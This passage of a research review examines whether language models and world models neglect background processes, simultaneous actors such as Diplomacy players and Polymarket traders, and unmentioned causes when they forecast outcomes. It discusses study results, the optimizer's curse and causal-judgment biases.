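Liang and colleagues tested the planner in five simulated settings. The robot had to fill coffee cups, water plants, boil water, topple dominoes and use fans to blow a ball through a maze. It trained on one or two tasks in each setting and then attempted 50 new ones with more objects and harder goals. Its success rate ranged from 92.7% for boiling water to 99.3% for coffee. A version that learned no new processes solved no tasks in four of the settings and 62% in the domino setting, where some tasks were impossible and the robot got credit for recognizing them.

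Timing also mattered. A planner with hand-written processes that all took the same time solved almost no tasks. An earlier STRIPS-style planner also struggled, although it received all the facts it needed to describe the scenes. It tried to treat filling and heating as effects of the robot's waiting and could not represent their different delays.

Liang and colleagues call a process "exogenous" if it runs without further effort from the robot, even when the robot started it. Most of the processes in these tasks are delayed side effects of the robot's actions, such as placing a jug or pushing a domino. But the conditions for a process don't include who brought them about, so the planner should predict a full jug just as readily if someone else had left the tap running.

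A separate list of processes helps only if it is complete. In the boiling task, the planner learned that water spills when the tap runs with no jug beneath it. It did not learn that water also spills when the jug is full, which contributed to its failures.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a model registers background changes by measuring its internal representations. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) compared how strongly the representations of two image-based world models responded to changes the agent did not make and to the agent's own motion. For one model, the response to these changes was 0.38 times as strong as the response to the agent's motion in a simple grid world, and 0.49 and 0.09 times as strong in two driving simulators. The ratios for the other model were similar.

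These models therefore respond to the background, though less strongly than to the agent's own motion. A low ratio is not by itself evidence of neglect, since less may have been happening in the background. The paper treats sensitivity to outside changes as interference, and its method reduced the first model's ratios by 87% to 99%. Reducing this sensitivity is useful when the background has no bearing on the decision, as with passing clouds, but dangerous when it does, as when the car ahead of a driver brakes.

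Researchers could look for something similar in language models with the kind of classifier that Li, Krishnan and Padman used on the car-wash questions. It would identify the state of something the agent has not touched, such as whether a pan left on a lit stove has become hot. If the classifier outputs "hot" but the model predicts that the pan is still cold, the model may have had the information and failed to use it. The test would need matching stories in which someone has turned the stove off, because the classifier could otherwise learn to output "hot" whenever the text mentions a stove.

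## Other actors who move at the same time

The processes in the previous section follow fixed rules. Other people's decisions are harder to predict, especially when everyone moves at once without seeing what the others have chosen. Ni and colleagues tested language models in two such settings, a board game and a betting market, using records of what people did.

### The game and the market

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control the armies and fleets of a European power in the early twentieth century and compete for 34 provinces called supply centers. Once a year, players add or remove units to match the number of supply centers they hold. There are no dice. All players write their orders in secret, and then every order takes effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring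 province, support another unit, or carry an army across water. If two units of equal strength try to enter the same province, both stay where they were. A unit with support beats one without, and defeated units then retreat. A player who orders an army from Paris to Burgundy therefore cannot know where it will end up without knowing what the neighbors have ordered.

Ni and colleagues replayed 33,279 games in which the players could not exchange messages. They used a program that applies the rules, and kept the 99.7% of games that it reproduced exactly. Each test question gives a model the current board and some orders, and the model writes out the whole next board. The model gets no map or list of legal orders.

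Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events by trading shares. A share's price, between 0 and 1, can be read as the market's estimate of the event's probability. The agent is usually a trader who has just placed a large order, and the model predicts the prices one hour later. Each trade is filled from a list of waiting offers that the records do not show, so even someone who knows every order can't be certain of the price.

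In both settings the researchers compared two conditions. In the own-action condition, a model sees the current situation and only the agent's orders. A real agent is always in this condition. In the all-actions condition, the model also sees the orders everyone else went on to give.

The study used two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Luna and Sol, without further training and with little reasoning before they answered. It also fine-tuned two much smaller open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples from each setting.

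### Predicting the next board

A Diplomacy prediction counts as an exact match only if every unit and supply center on the board is right.

| Forecaster | All-actions, every phase | Own-action, every phase | Own-action, movement phases | Own-action, retreats and adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 1.4% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7% | 20.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
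| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 40.0% |
| Rule: every order shown succeeds, all other units stay put | 51.1% | 7.7% | 1.9% | 13.6% |
| Random legal orders for the others, then the rules program | – | 8.5% | 0.2% | 16.9% |
| DipNet's orders for the others, then the rules program | – | 24.7% | 0.1% | 49.6% |

Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet, the program in the last row, on more than 150,000 human games to choose orders as people do.

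Every model did far worse without the other players' orders. In movement phases, where the orders interact most, no model beat a static-world rule that carries out the agent's own orders and leaves everyone else's units where they are. GPT-6-Sol also did no better than the rule in retreats and adjustments, whereas the fine-tuned models did almost three times as well.

More training data mostly taught the models the rules of the game. With 320,000 examples instead of 5,000, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 48.9% to 88.4% in the all-actions condition, but only from 16.2% to 25.4% in the own-action condition. Its accuracy in movement phases never exceeded 1.9% when it wasn't shown the other players' orders. Making the model larger helped even less. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters all scored between 20.1% and 20.8% in the own-action condition.

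Past moves might reveal what the other players intend, so Ni and colleagues also showed the models up to ten earlier phases. One earlier phase raised GPT-6-Sol's own-action score from 7.5% to 11.9%, but with ten it fell to 9.8%. GPT-6-Luna's score fell steadily from 6.7% to 3.4% as it saw more phases. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to use the history rose from 19.9% to a peak of 22.2%. None of these models reached 2% in movement phases.

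The number of opponents does not fully explain these low scores. In two-player games, which the fine-tuned models were not trained on, Qwen3-8B predicted 53.0% of boards correctly after movement phases when it was given the rival's orders. Without those orders, it predicted 0.9% correctly, and the rule of assuming the rival does nothing scored 1.0%.

### Predicting the next price

The differences on Polymarket were smaller. Accuracy there means correctly predicting whether the price will fall, rise or stay the same.

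| Forecaster | All-actions | Own-action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 66.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Conventional statistical model | 68.8% | 61.4% |

Seeing everyone else's orders improved Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about 22 points when the agent was idle, but by only about one point when the agent had just placed a large order. The agent's own large order often drives the price, so other traders' orders account for less of the change. An agent that ignores other traders will therefore lose much more accuracy while it waits than just after a large trade of its own.

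The GPT-6 models also overestimated the chance that the price would not change, and the error grew as the forecast period lengthened from five minutes to a day. This looks like neglect of everything else that happens in a day. In one set of 24-hour forecasts, GPT-6-Luna predicted no change in 34.2% of cases when given only the agent's orders, but the price stayed the same in 3.6%.

However, GPT-6-Luna predicted no change even more often, in 45.4% of cases, when the prompt included every trader's orders. If its only error had been to leave out the other traders, this information should have improved its predictions. It may have given too little weight to news and the hidden offers, or it may predict "no change" too often in general, as the models in *EnvSimBench* did. Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on all three forecast periods, gave probabilities close to the true frequencies.

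Predicting no change is also a reasonable way to guess the price itself. Over 24 hours, that guess was off by 0.99 cents on average, and no model did better. The mistake is treating the current price as almost certain to last when it is only the best single guess.

### Replacing the agent's orders

An agent compares actions by predicting what would happen if it took each one, including those it will never take. The Diplomacy rules program can compute these outcomes exactly, because it can change one player's orders and keep the other players' orders fixed.

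Suppose that in the board game Diplomacy, France has an army in Paris and Germany is moving an army from Munich to Burgundy with support from another army. If France orders its army into Burgundy, the stronger German attack wins and the French army stays in Paris. Ordering it to hold leads to the same board. A forecaster who ignores the German move will predict that the first order puts the French army in Burgundy and the second leaves it in Paris.

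Ni and colleagues tested this on 504 movement phases, each from two players' points of view. They replaced the recorded orders with four alternatives, such as ordering every unit to hold or changing a single unit's order. Some replacements left the true next board unchanged, and the table shows how often the models predicted a change anyway. It also shows the average number of changes to units and supply centers that the models predicted across all tests, compared with a true average of 3.9.

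| Model | False changes, own-action | False changes, all-actions | Predicted changes, own-action | Predicted changes, all-actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 45.9% | 89.7% | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.4% | 83.3% | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 51.5% | 33.1% | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 59.6% | 29.4% | 5.6 | 4.3 |

The models could give too much weight to the agent's action and too little to the moves that would cancel it. The fine-tuned models fit this explanation, since they predicted too many changes and improved greatly once they had the other players' orders.

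But ordinary prediction error would produce the same pattern. The model makes one prediction for the original orders and another for the replacement. If it predicts that Turkey attacks in one and holds in the other, the two boards will differ even though France's order didn't cause the difference. In that case the model accounts for Turkey, but inconsistently. Checking whose units differ between the predictions could separate the two explanations. Neglect should produce false changes mainly among the agent's own units and the units they touch, while inconsistent predictions should produce them all over the map.

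Overweighting does not easily explain the GPT-6 models' results. The models made about the right number of changes when the other players' orders were missing, and far too many when the orders were supplied. Some of this was noise. When given the same all-actions prompt repeatedly, GPT-6-Sol predicted the same changes every time in only 3 of 17 cases, and GPT-6-Luna in 2. Two predictions for identical orders would often have differed, so much of the 83% and 90% is probably unrelated to how the models weigh actions.

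The evidence of overweighting from Polymarket is somewhat better. Ni and colleagues reversed the agent's orders, so that buying became selling, and compared the predicted effect on the price with the average effect of similar orders in the records. GPT-6-Sol's predicted effects were 2.94 times too large on average and GPT-6-Luna's 1.74 times, while the fine-tuned models' were slightly too small. But random variation between answers also inflates the average size of a difference, and the orders in the records did not necessarily cause the price movements that followed them.

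### Plans that work only inside the model

Ni and colleagues tested how these errors affect planning by having an agent play 500 games inside each model. DipNet chose the agent's orders, and the model predicted the board after each phase. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centers after ten phases as it started with. They then replayed the agent's orders in the real game against six DipNet opponents, which could respond to the true board.

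| Model | Own-action, success inside the model | Own-action, success when replayed | All-actions, success inside the model | All-actions, success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |

The fall from about 83% to about 41% exaggerates the models' optimism. In the replay, the agent had to follow orders written for a board that no longer existed, and any order that had become illegal was void. Even a good plan could fail because the agent couldn't adjust it for ten phases. A fairer comparison is with DipNet playing the real game directly, choosing its orders from the true board each time. It succeeded in 65.0% of those games, so three of the four models overestimated the same player's chances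 by about 18 percentage points.

This is some of the study's best evidence for neglect, because the error has the direction that neglect would produce. Opponents who do little in the model's predictions take few supply centers from the agent. General optimism does not explain it well, because the same fine-tuned models put success at about 56%, below the true rate, when they received the opponents' orders. (The GPT-6 models' all-actions figures are less informative, since a game counted as a failure if a model produced an impossible board, and GPT-6-Luna often did.)

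The optimism could still have come from the prediction format, which required each model to write down one board per phase. Suppose a neighboring army stays where it is with probability 0.4 and moves to each of six other provinces with probability 0.1. The best single guess is that it stays, although it will probably move. A model could estimate all of these probabilities correctly and still predict a board on which hardly anyone attacks, and over ten phases the agent would seem much safer than it was. Such a model would not be neglecting the rivals in the sense used here, but an agent relying on its predictions would make the same mistakes as if it were. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a range of possible rival moves instead of a single prediction.

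Games simulated by a language model are still useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained a small model to copy the agent's orders from successful games and tested it on 200 new starts. It succeeded in 47.5% of the tests after training on 1,000 real games, compared with 43.0% after training on 1,000 simulated games. Adding 1,000 simulated games to 1,000 real ones raised the figure to 53.5%, close to the 54.0% achieved with 2,000 real games. But 2,000 simulated games alone gave only 47.5%. The language model also overestimated success, counting 72.5% of its games as successes when the rate in the real game from the same starts was 62.9%.

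A world model can also help as the starting point for the agent itself. After the researchers trained their best Qwen3-1.7B world model on 1,000 real games, it succeeded in 59.5% of the tests, almost as often as DipNet, at 61.0%. Learning how orders change the board seems to have helped the model choose them, even though it predicted other players poorly.

### Choosing the plan with the best forecast

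In another experiment, the agent considered several sets of orders in each movement phase, and a model predicted the board after each one. The agent then chose the set with the best predicted result. In the all-actions condition, having more sets helped, and with ten sets, the best Qwen3-1.7B model was nearly as useful as the rules program. In the own-action condition, the agent gained almost nothing. The predicted gain of the chosen orders kept rising with the number of sets, but the actual gain did not.

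Part of this gap would appear even if the model had no bias. Suppose every plan would really gain one supply center, and the model forecasts either 0 or 2 for each plan with equal probability, so its forecasts are right on average. The agent picks a plan with the highest forecast. With two plans, the chance that at least one has a forecast of 2 is 3/4, so the chosen plan's forecast averages 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

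| Plans compared | Average forecast for the chosen plan | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1 |

The agent tends to choose the plan whose value it overestimates most. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's example of three options that are all worth zero, whose estimates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth, on average, 0.85 less than estimated.

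The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, expected disappointment falls from 0.85 when the options are equally good to 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart, and to 0.07 when they are three units apart. A Diplomacy player choosing among ten sensible openings therefore has more reason to worry about the effect than a chess player choosing between a winning move and a blunder.

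People make this mistake too when they use one model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefits. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*, and all but two used one model for both.

Neglecting other actors makes the problem worse because it affects the ratings of some plans more than others. Suppose a defensive plan gains one supply center whatever the neighbors do. An attack gains two if the neighbors stay put but loses one if they strike back, which they do with probability 0.7. On average the attack gains 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1. A model that ignores the neighbors will rate the attack at 2 and choose it every time. The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that would be excellent if nobody else acted.

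Running more simulations reduces random error but does not correct the neglect of other actors. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), which studies planning with video-based world models, notes that simulating each action more often reduces the variance of its estimated value but not its bias. In the example above, the attack would still look like the best choice in all of a thousand simulations if the neighbors were passive in each one.

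The selection effect cannot explain the optimism in the 500 planned games. DipNet chose the agent's orders without using the model's forecasts of success, so the selection did not favor plans that the model happened to overrate.

### How much of this is neglect

Even a perfect forecaster would do worse without the other players' orders, so the fall from 65.1% to 20.8% is not by itself evidence of neglect. Suppose each of six rivals has a favorite set of orders and chooses it half the time, independently of the others. A forecaster who knew this would predict the six favorites and be right about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶), which is roughly the models' accuracy in movement phases. The real limit may be higher because different orders sometimes lead to the same board, but nobody has measured it.

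DipNet's results suggest that the limit is low. Paquette and colleagues found that it predicted a single power's complete orders correctly only 23.5% of the time. In Ni and colleagues' test, combining its predictions for all the other powers with the rules program gave the right board in 24.7% of cases, and Qwen3-1.7B reached 25.4% with the most training data. These two very different methods reached about the same accuracy. Once a model has learned how people usually play, most of its remaining error probably arises because its input doesn't include the orders these particular players wrote down.

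Predicting that nobody else would move did as well as any model in movement phases, but this doesn't show that the models assumed nobody would move. When a unit will probably move but no single destination is likely, a forecaster who must predict one board may be right to leave it in place.

Adjustment phases are easier to judge because the prompt shows that other players will act. In one of the study's examples, Russia has no orders to give, but the board description shows that England and Turkey must each remove a unit and that France and Italy may each add one. More than 700 outcomes are possible, so predicting the exact one would take luck. But anyone who read the prompt and knew the rules could tell that a prediction of no change is certain to be wrong.

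GPT-6-Sol may have been making that kind of mistake. It scored 13.7% in retreats and adjustments, about the same as assuming that nobody else acts and lower than the 16.9% from giving the other players random legal orders. However, the rules program worked out the results of the random orders, whereas GPT-6-Sol had to work out results itself and got them right only 71.4% of the time in these phases when it saw all the orders. Exact match also gives no credit to a forecaster who realizes that England must remove a unit but picks the wrong one. Counting how many other players' units each model expected to change would show whether it had overlooked them.

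When Ni and colleagues asked GPT-6-Sol to predict the other players' orders as well as the next board, its accuracy rose from 7.5% to 11.9%, even though the prompt contained no new facts about the game. GPT-6-Luna improved from 6.7% to 9.3%, and on Polymarket, asking about the other traders raised GPT-6-Sol's accuracy from 48.5% to 52.6%. These improvements are the strongest evidence that GPT-6-Sol had information it was not using. They satisfy much of the test for neglect, because the model used that information better when a question drew attention to it.

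Most of the benefit in Diplomacy probably came from the easier phases, retreats and adjustments. When the rules program worked out the results of GPT-6-Sol's predicted orders, the board was right in 17.1% of all cases but in only 0.1% of movement phases, which implies about 34% in the easier phases. GPT-6-Sol still predicted only 20.7% of individual orders correctly, while naming each unit's most common order got 22.6% right. It therefore seems to have neglected some predictable moves, such as compulsory removals, and to have been unable to predict most of the others.

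The improvement may have other causes. In Diplomacy, the model wrote down the other players' orders before the board, which gave it more room to reason when it was otherwise reasoning very little. Three worked examples, with no question about the other players, raised its score even further, to 14.1%. In a separate test on games with negotiation, GPT-6-Sol scored 8.9% without the players' messages, 11.1% with them, and 10.2% when the researchers blanked out the text, so more than half of that improvement didn't depend on what the messages said. Extra room to reason is a weaker explanation for the Polymarket result, because the requested answer listed the prices before the other traders' behavior.

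Another study suggests that language models are better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek against computer opponents. In each round, both players choose one of two places, and the seeker wins if the choices match. The researchers programmed the opponents, so they could compare a model's forecast with the exact probability of each move.

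Telling GPT-5.4 what its opponent believed raised the share of its choices that matched the best available action from 66.7% to 96.3% over 54 decisions. Asking the model to state that belief for itself before forecasting the opponent's move reduced its forecast error only from 0.064 to 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The forecasting question had already directed its attention to the opponent, but it lacked an accurate idea of the opponent's thinking, which a reminder could not supply.

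Extending Ni and colleagues' tests could separate neglect from ignorance more decisively. DipNet assigns a probability to every order it might give. Researchers could have DipNet opponents choose orders at random according to those probabilities, draw thousands of sets of orders for the same board, and run each set through the rules program. This would give the correct probability of every outcome for someone who knows how the opponents play but not which orders they have written. The language models would then forecast probabilities, such as the chance that France still holds Paris after the phase, instead of predicting a single board.

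A test of the question's effect would also need a placebo, and it could follow the design Chen and Chen (2026) used in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*. In a text game about household tasks, an agent scored four possible actions, each with a note attached, and the researchers varied only the notes. True descriptions of what would happen next raised the accuracy of three models' choices by 8.1 to 11.0 percentage points. The models' own predictions changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, about as little as the placebo, which was neutral text of the same length. Predictions attached to the wrong actions lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 8.2 points, which showed that the models did read the notes.

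A version for Diplomacy would compare five prompts:

- one with no extra question;
- one that asks what the other players will do;
- one that asks an equally long question about the purpose of the agent's own orders;
- one that supplies predictions of the others' orders taken from a different board;
- one that supplies the opponents' true probabilities.

If the model is neglecting the other players, its first forecasts should be too close to what would happen if nobody else moved. Asking about the other players should bring the forecasts closer to the correct probabilities, while asking about the agent's own orders should not. The test should include boards on which a rival is likely to help the agent, such as by leaving a supply center undefended, because correcting the neglect should make those forecasts more optimistic. If the forecasts improve only when the model is given the true probabilities,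 the model lacked enough information about its opponents.

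## Unmentioned causes and outcomes that would have come anyway

A prompt never lists everything that could affect an outcome. A medical record may state that a patient took a pill and recovered, without mentioning rest, other treatments or the body's defenses. A forecaster who ignores these will give the pill too much credit. Some researchers measure how much probability language models leave for causes that a description omits. Others show models records in which the outcome is just as common without the action, and test whether the models still attribute the outcome to the action.

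### Two stated causes and a leak

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on a task in which two causes can each produce the same effect. In one story, high urbanization causes high socio-economic mobility, and so does low interest in religion. Each question states whether some of these are present and asks how likely another is, from 0 to 100. Three of the 11 questions ask about the effect given the causes, two about one cause given the other, and six about a cause when the effect is known to be present or absent.

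The stories do not say how strong the causes are or how often anything happens, so the answers depend on what the forecaster assumes. To recover those assumptions, the researchers fitted this formula to each model's answers and to the students':

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause, when present, produces the effect. The "leak" b is the chance that something unmentioned produces it. The effect is absent only if neither the causes present nor anything unmentioned produces it, so the formula multiplies the chances of each failing to do so and subtracts the product from 1.

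With one active cause, the probability of the outcome is 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.905 when m = 0.9 and b = 0.05, and 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 when m = 0.6 and b = 0.3.

| Stated causes present | Strong causes, small leak (m = 0.9, b = 0.05) | Weaker causes, large leak (m = 0.6, b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.905 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.991 | 0.888 |
| Difference made by one cause alone | 0.855 | 0.42 |

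Both forecasters expect the effect when one cause is present but disagree about how much the cause contributes. The first thinks it raises the probability by 0.855 and the second by only 0.42. If the cause is an action an agent could take, the leak is the baseline probability without that action, and a leak that is too small makes the action look more useful than it is.

### How much models leave for other causes

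Dettki and colleagues scored each set of answers by subtracting the leak from the average strength of the two causes. The score would be 0.85 for the first forecaster in the table and 0.3 for the second. A score of 1 means the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else ever does.

Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1. A smaller group of models scored lower than the students when answering immediately, but matched or slightly exceeded them when reasoning step by step first. Reasoning made little difference to the models that already scored high, and slightly lowered some of their scores.

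The result is surprising, since people often ignore alternative causes when they make predictions. Part of the gap may come from how the students answered. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison with the same students, notes that they used a slider that started at 50, whereas the models wrote a number. The students may have left the slider closer to the middle than they meant to. Their answers covered a range of 66 points, compared with at least 78 for each of the four models in that study.

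This could change the fitted leak considerably. Suppose a student believes the effect has a probability of 0.05 without a cause and 0.905 with one, but moves the slider only three quarters of the way from 50 to each answer. The recorded answers are about 0.16 and 0.80. Fitting the formula to these answers gives a leak of 0.16 and a strength of 0.77, although the student believes unmentioned causes produce the effect with a probability of only 0.05.

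### Discounting one cause because of another

The same task measures "explaining away". If a lawn is wet, rain is a likely cause, but it becomes less likely once someone learns that the sprinkler was on. Dettki and colleagues measured how far, once the effect was known, the probability of one cause dropped when the other turned out to be present. The drop was about 0.1 for the students and larger for most models. In a companion paper, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), 27 of 30 models explained away at least somewhat, and 24 did so more than people did.

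Models seem to be better than people at this, but the size of the drop also depends on the leak. Suppose each stated cause is present half the time. Applying Bayes' rule to the two forecasters above gives:

| Probability of the first cause, given the effect | Small leak | Large leak |
|---|---|---|
| The second cause is absent | 0.948 | 0.706 |
| The second cause is present | 0.523 | 0.552 |
| Drop | 0.425 | 0.154 |

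Both forecasters reason correctly from their own assumptions. The second forecaster's drop is smaller because something unmentioned could have produced the effect even without the second cause. A model can therefore explain away strongly partly because it allows little for unmentioned causes. Dettki found that the models which explained away strongly and kept the two causes independent had leaks of 0 to 0.1 and strengths of 0.75 to 0.99. The others had leaks of 0.15 to 0.62 and strengths of 0.25 to 0.82.

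The students' drop of 0.1 is smaller than either figure in the table. Other research reviewed in the 2025 comparison also finds that people often explain away too little. But differences in reasoning skill don't account for the whole gap between people and models.

The models have a clearer advantage over the students on questions that ask about one cause given only the other. The two causes are independent, so learning that one is present should not change the probability of the other, regardless of the leak. The students still raised their estimates, while most models did not.

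### Causes that the prompt mentions

A background cause may appear in the prompt, or the forecaster may have to think of it. When the prompt states two causes and an agent predicts the effect of one, the other is a *mentioned* background cause. The results so far suggest that models use mentioned causes well. They predict the effect more confidently when both causes are present, and they discount one cause when they learn of the other. The leak instead measures how much models allow for *unmentioned* causes.

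*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports that newer models also handle background conditions that they must infer from the prompt. In one type of question, several news sources cover a claim, and a model can judge from each source's record of past mistakes whether it is careful or careless. Potash asked for the probability of the claim in one conversation. In separate conversations, he asked how likely a source was to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if that source were careful or careless. The direct answer should equal the sum of the claim's probabilities in the two cases, each weighted by the probability of that case, as in the formula at the start of this report.

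The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. If these models had ignored the chance of a careless source unless asked about it, the gap would have been much larger. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had an average gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. This tests consistency, so a model could pass even if all its answers were wrong, as long as they were consistent with each other.

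### Whether a small leak is a mistake

Dettki and colleagues point out that the two-cause questions have no single correct answer. Their prompts did not say whether to count unmentioned causes. A student may read the story as a description of the real world, where schools and wars also affect social mobility, while a model may treat it as a self-contained puzzle. In the version used in 2025, the reader has to assume a world that "works like this", so it is reasonable to treat the story as self-contained.

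One result suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro treats the stories as puzzles more out of habit than by choice. The researchers replaced the names in the stories with random strings of characters. A forecaster who drew on general knowledge would probably leave more room for unmentioned causes in the meaningful version, since anyone can think of other causes of social mobility but nobody can know what else might cause "epfJBdOKh8". Gemini 2.5 Pro's score stayed near 1 in both versions. It may have known about the other causes and considered them irrelevant, or it may not have thought of them.

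Explicit instructions could separate these explanations if models follow them. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether they do, using logical questions about incomplete records. One record shows that a software service passed its tests but does not mention whether anyone approved its release. One rule treats the unmentioned approval as unknown, another treats it as false, and a third treats it as false only if the prompt lists approvals among the things it records completely. Six models answered each question under all three rules. When the correct answer depended on the rule, Llama 4 Scout got all three versions right in 18% of cases, the lowest share, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 99%, the highest.

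Many of the errors were the opposite of what a small leak would produce. Under the third rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "unknown" every time the record was incomplete. When the prompt said that the list of relevant facts was complete, so that any missing fact was false, the model was right only 62% of the time. So models do not always assume that whatever a prompt omits is absent. However, these questions were about facts rather than probabilities, and a model might treat a missing approval differently from a missing cause.

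Researchers could give the two-cause task in three versions: the original, one stating that nothing else can produce the effect, and one stating that other things sometimes do. If a model's leak is near zero in the first version and rises in the third, its original answers may only reflect how it read the story. To test for neglect, researchers could also ask "what else could cause this?" and check whether the leak rises in a realistic story but not in the one with random names.

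### Outcomes that come just as often without the action

In the two-cause task, forecasters had to guess the baseline. In a contingency task, they can calculate it. They see a list of cases, some with an action and some without, and judge whether the action makes a difference. The standard measure is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a technician restarts a router on 50 of the occasions when the internet connection fails, and leaves it alone on 20 others.

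| | Connection returns within five minutes | Connection stays down |
|---|---|---|
| Router restarted | 40 | 10 |
| Router left alone | 16 | 4 |

The connection returns after 40 of 50 restarts, or 80%. It also returns on 16 of the 20 occasions when the technician does nothing, also 80%, so ΔP is zero. In the earlier formula, the leak is 0.8 and the strength of the restart is 0. The technician can correctly predict that the connection will probably return after a restart and still be wrong to think that restarting helps. Psychologists call this mistake the illusion of causality.

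ΔP measures the action's effect only if the two groups of cases are otherwise alike. If the technician restarts the router only during the worst failures, restarting could help even though ΔP is zero.

### Judging treatments that make no difference

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted the contingency task for three language models. They generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, recording who took a treatment and who recovered. ΔP was zero in every list. In most prompts, the researchers told the model to act as a hospital doctor and rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"). The model had to reply with only a number, and the researchers counted any answer above 0 as a sign of the illusion.

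Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in a shorter paper with the same main title, asked about each list ten times.

| Model | Average rating, 2024 | Ratings of zero, 2024 | Average rating, 2025 | Ratings of zero, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.2 | 0% | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 12.1% | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 28.5% | 33.1 | 20.5% |

All three models erred by this standard, GPT-4o-mini the most. The second paper tested the same three models, and its averages for a single run at default settings are identical to those in the first, so it is not an independent replication.

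The scale makes the ratings hard to interpret. Claude and Gemini both had a median rating of 50, which the prompt defined as "quite effective". But people often use the middle of a scale to mean "I can't tell", and models may have learned to do the same. Models may also avoid the ends of a scale, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. Because ratings could not go below 0, either tendency would look like a belief that the treatment works.

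The ratings of 50 may have another explanation. In the one list the paper prints, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who did not. (The paper's summary of this list gives 80% for both groups, but ΔP is zero either way.) A model that ignored the untreated patients and reported the recovery rate among treated patients would answer 50, and so would a model that was unsure. Lists with recovery rates other than 50% would distinguish the two. If 80% of patients recover with or without the treatment, a model that ignores the untreated patients should answer about 80, while one that is unsure should still answer about 50.

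Neither explanation accounts for GPT-4o-mini's average of 75, if the printed list is typical. The order of the patients may have contributed. The first 13 patients in that list all took the medicine and recovered, and the 13 who took it and did not recover come at the end. Carro and colleagues propose testing the effect of order.

The papers also don't include treatments that work for comparison. If GPT-4o-mini rated a useless drug 75 and a good one 95, its ratings would reflect the outcomes of untreated patients but be too high overall. If it rated both 75, its ratings would not reflect those outcomes at all.

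### Whether wording mattered

The name of the treatment made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's and Claude's ratings. The lists described four types of treatment: invented drugs, unnamed ones such as "medicine A", alternative treatments such as acupuncture, and established drugs such as paracetamol. The models tended to rate invented and unnamed treatments slightly higher. If they had been relying on medical knowledge, they should have rated the established drugs much higher than the invented ones. Gemini's ratings varied the most between the four types.

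Prompt wording had a modest effect in another of the 2024 experiments, which asked the models to write headlines for summaries of studies that had found meaningless correlations, first as a journalist and then as a senior researcher. The share of headlines that claimed or suggested causation fell from 35.4% to 30.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 17.5% to 12.9% for Claude, but rose from 28.9% to 30.9% for Gemini. An earlier study found exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people.

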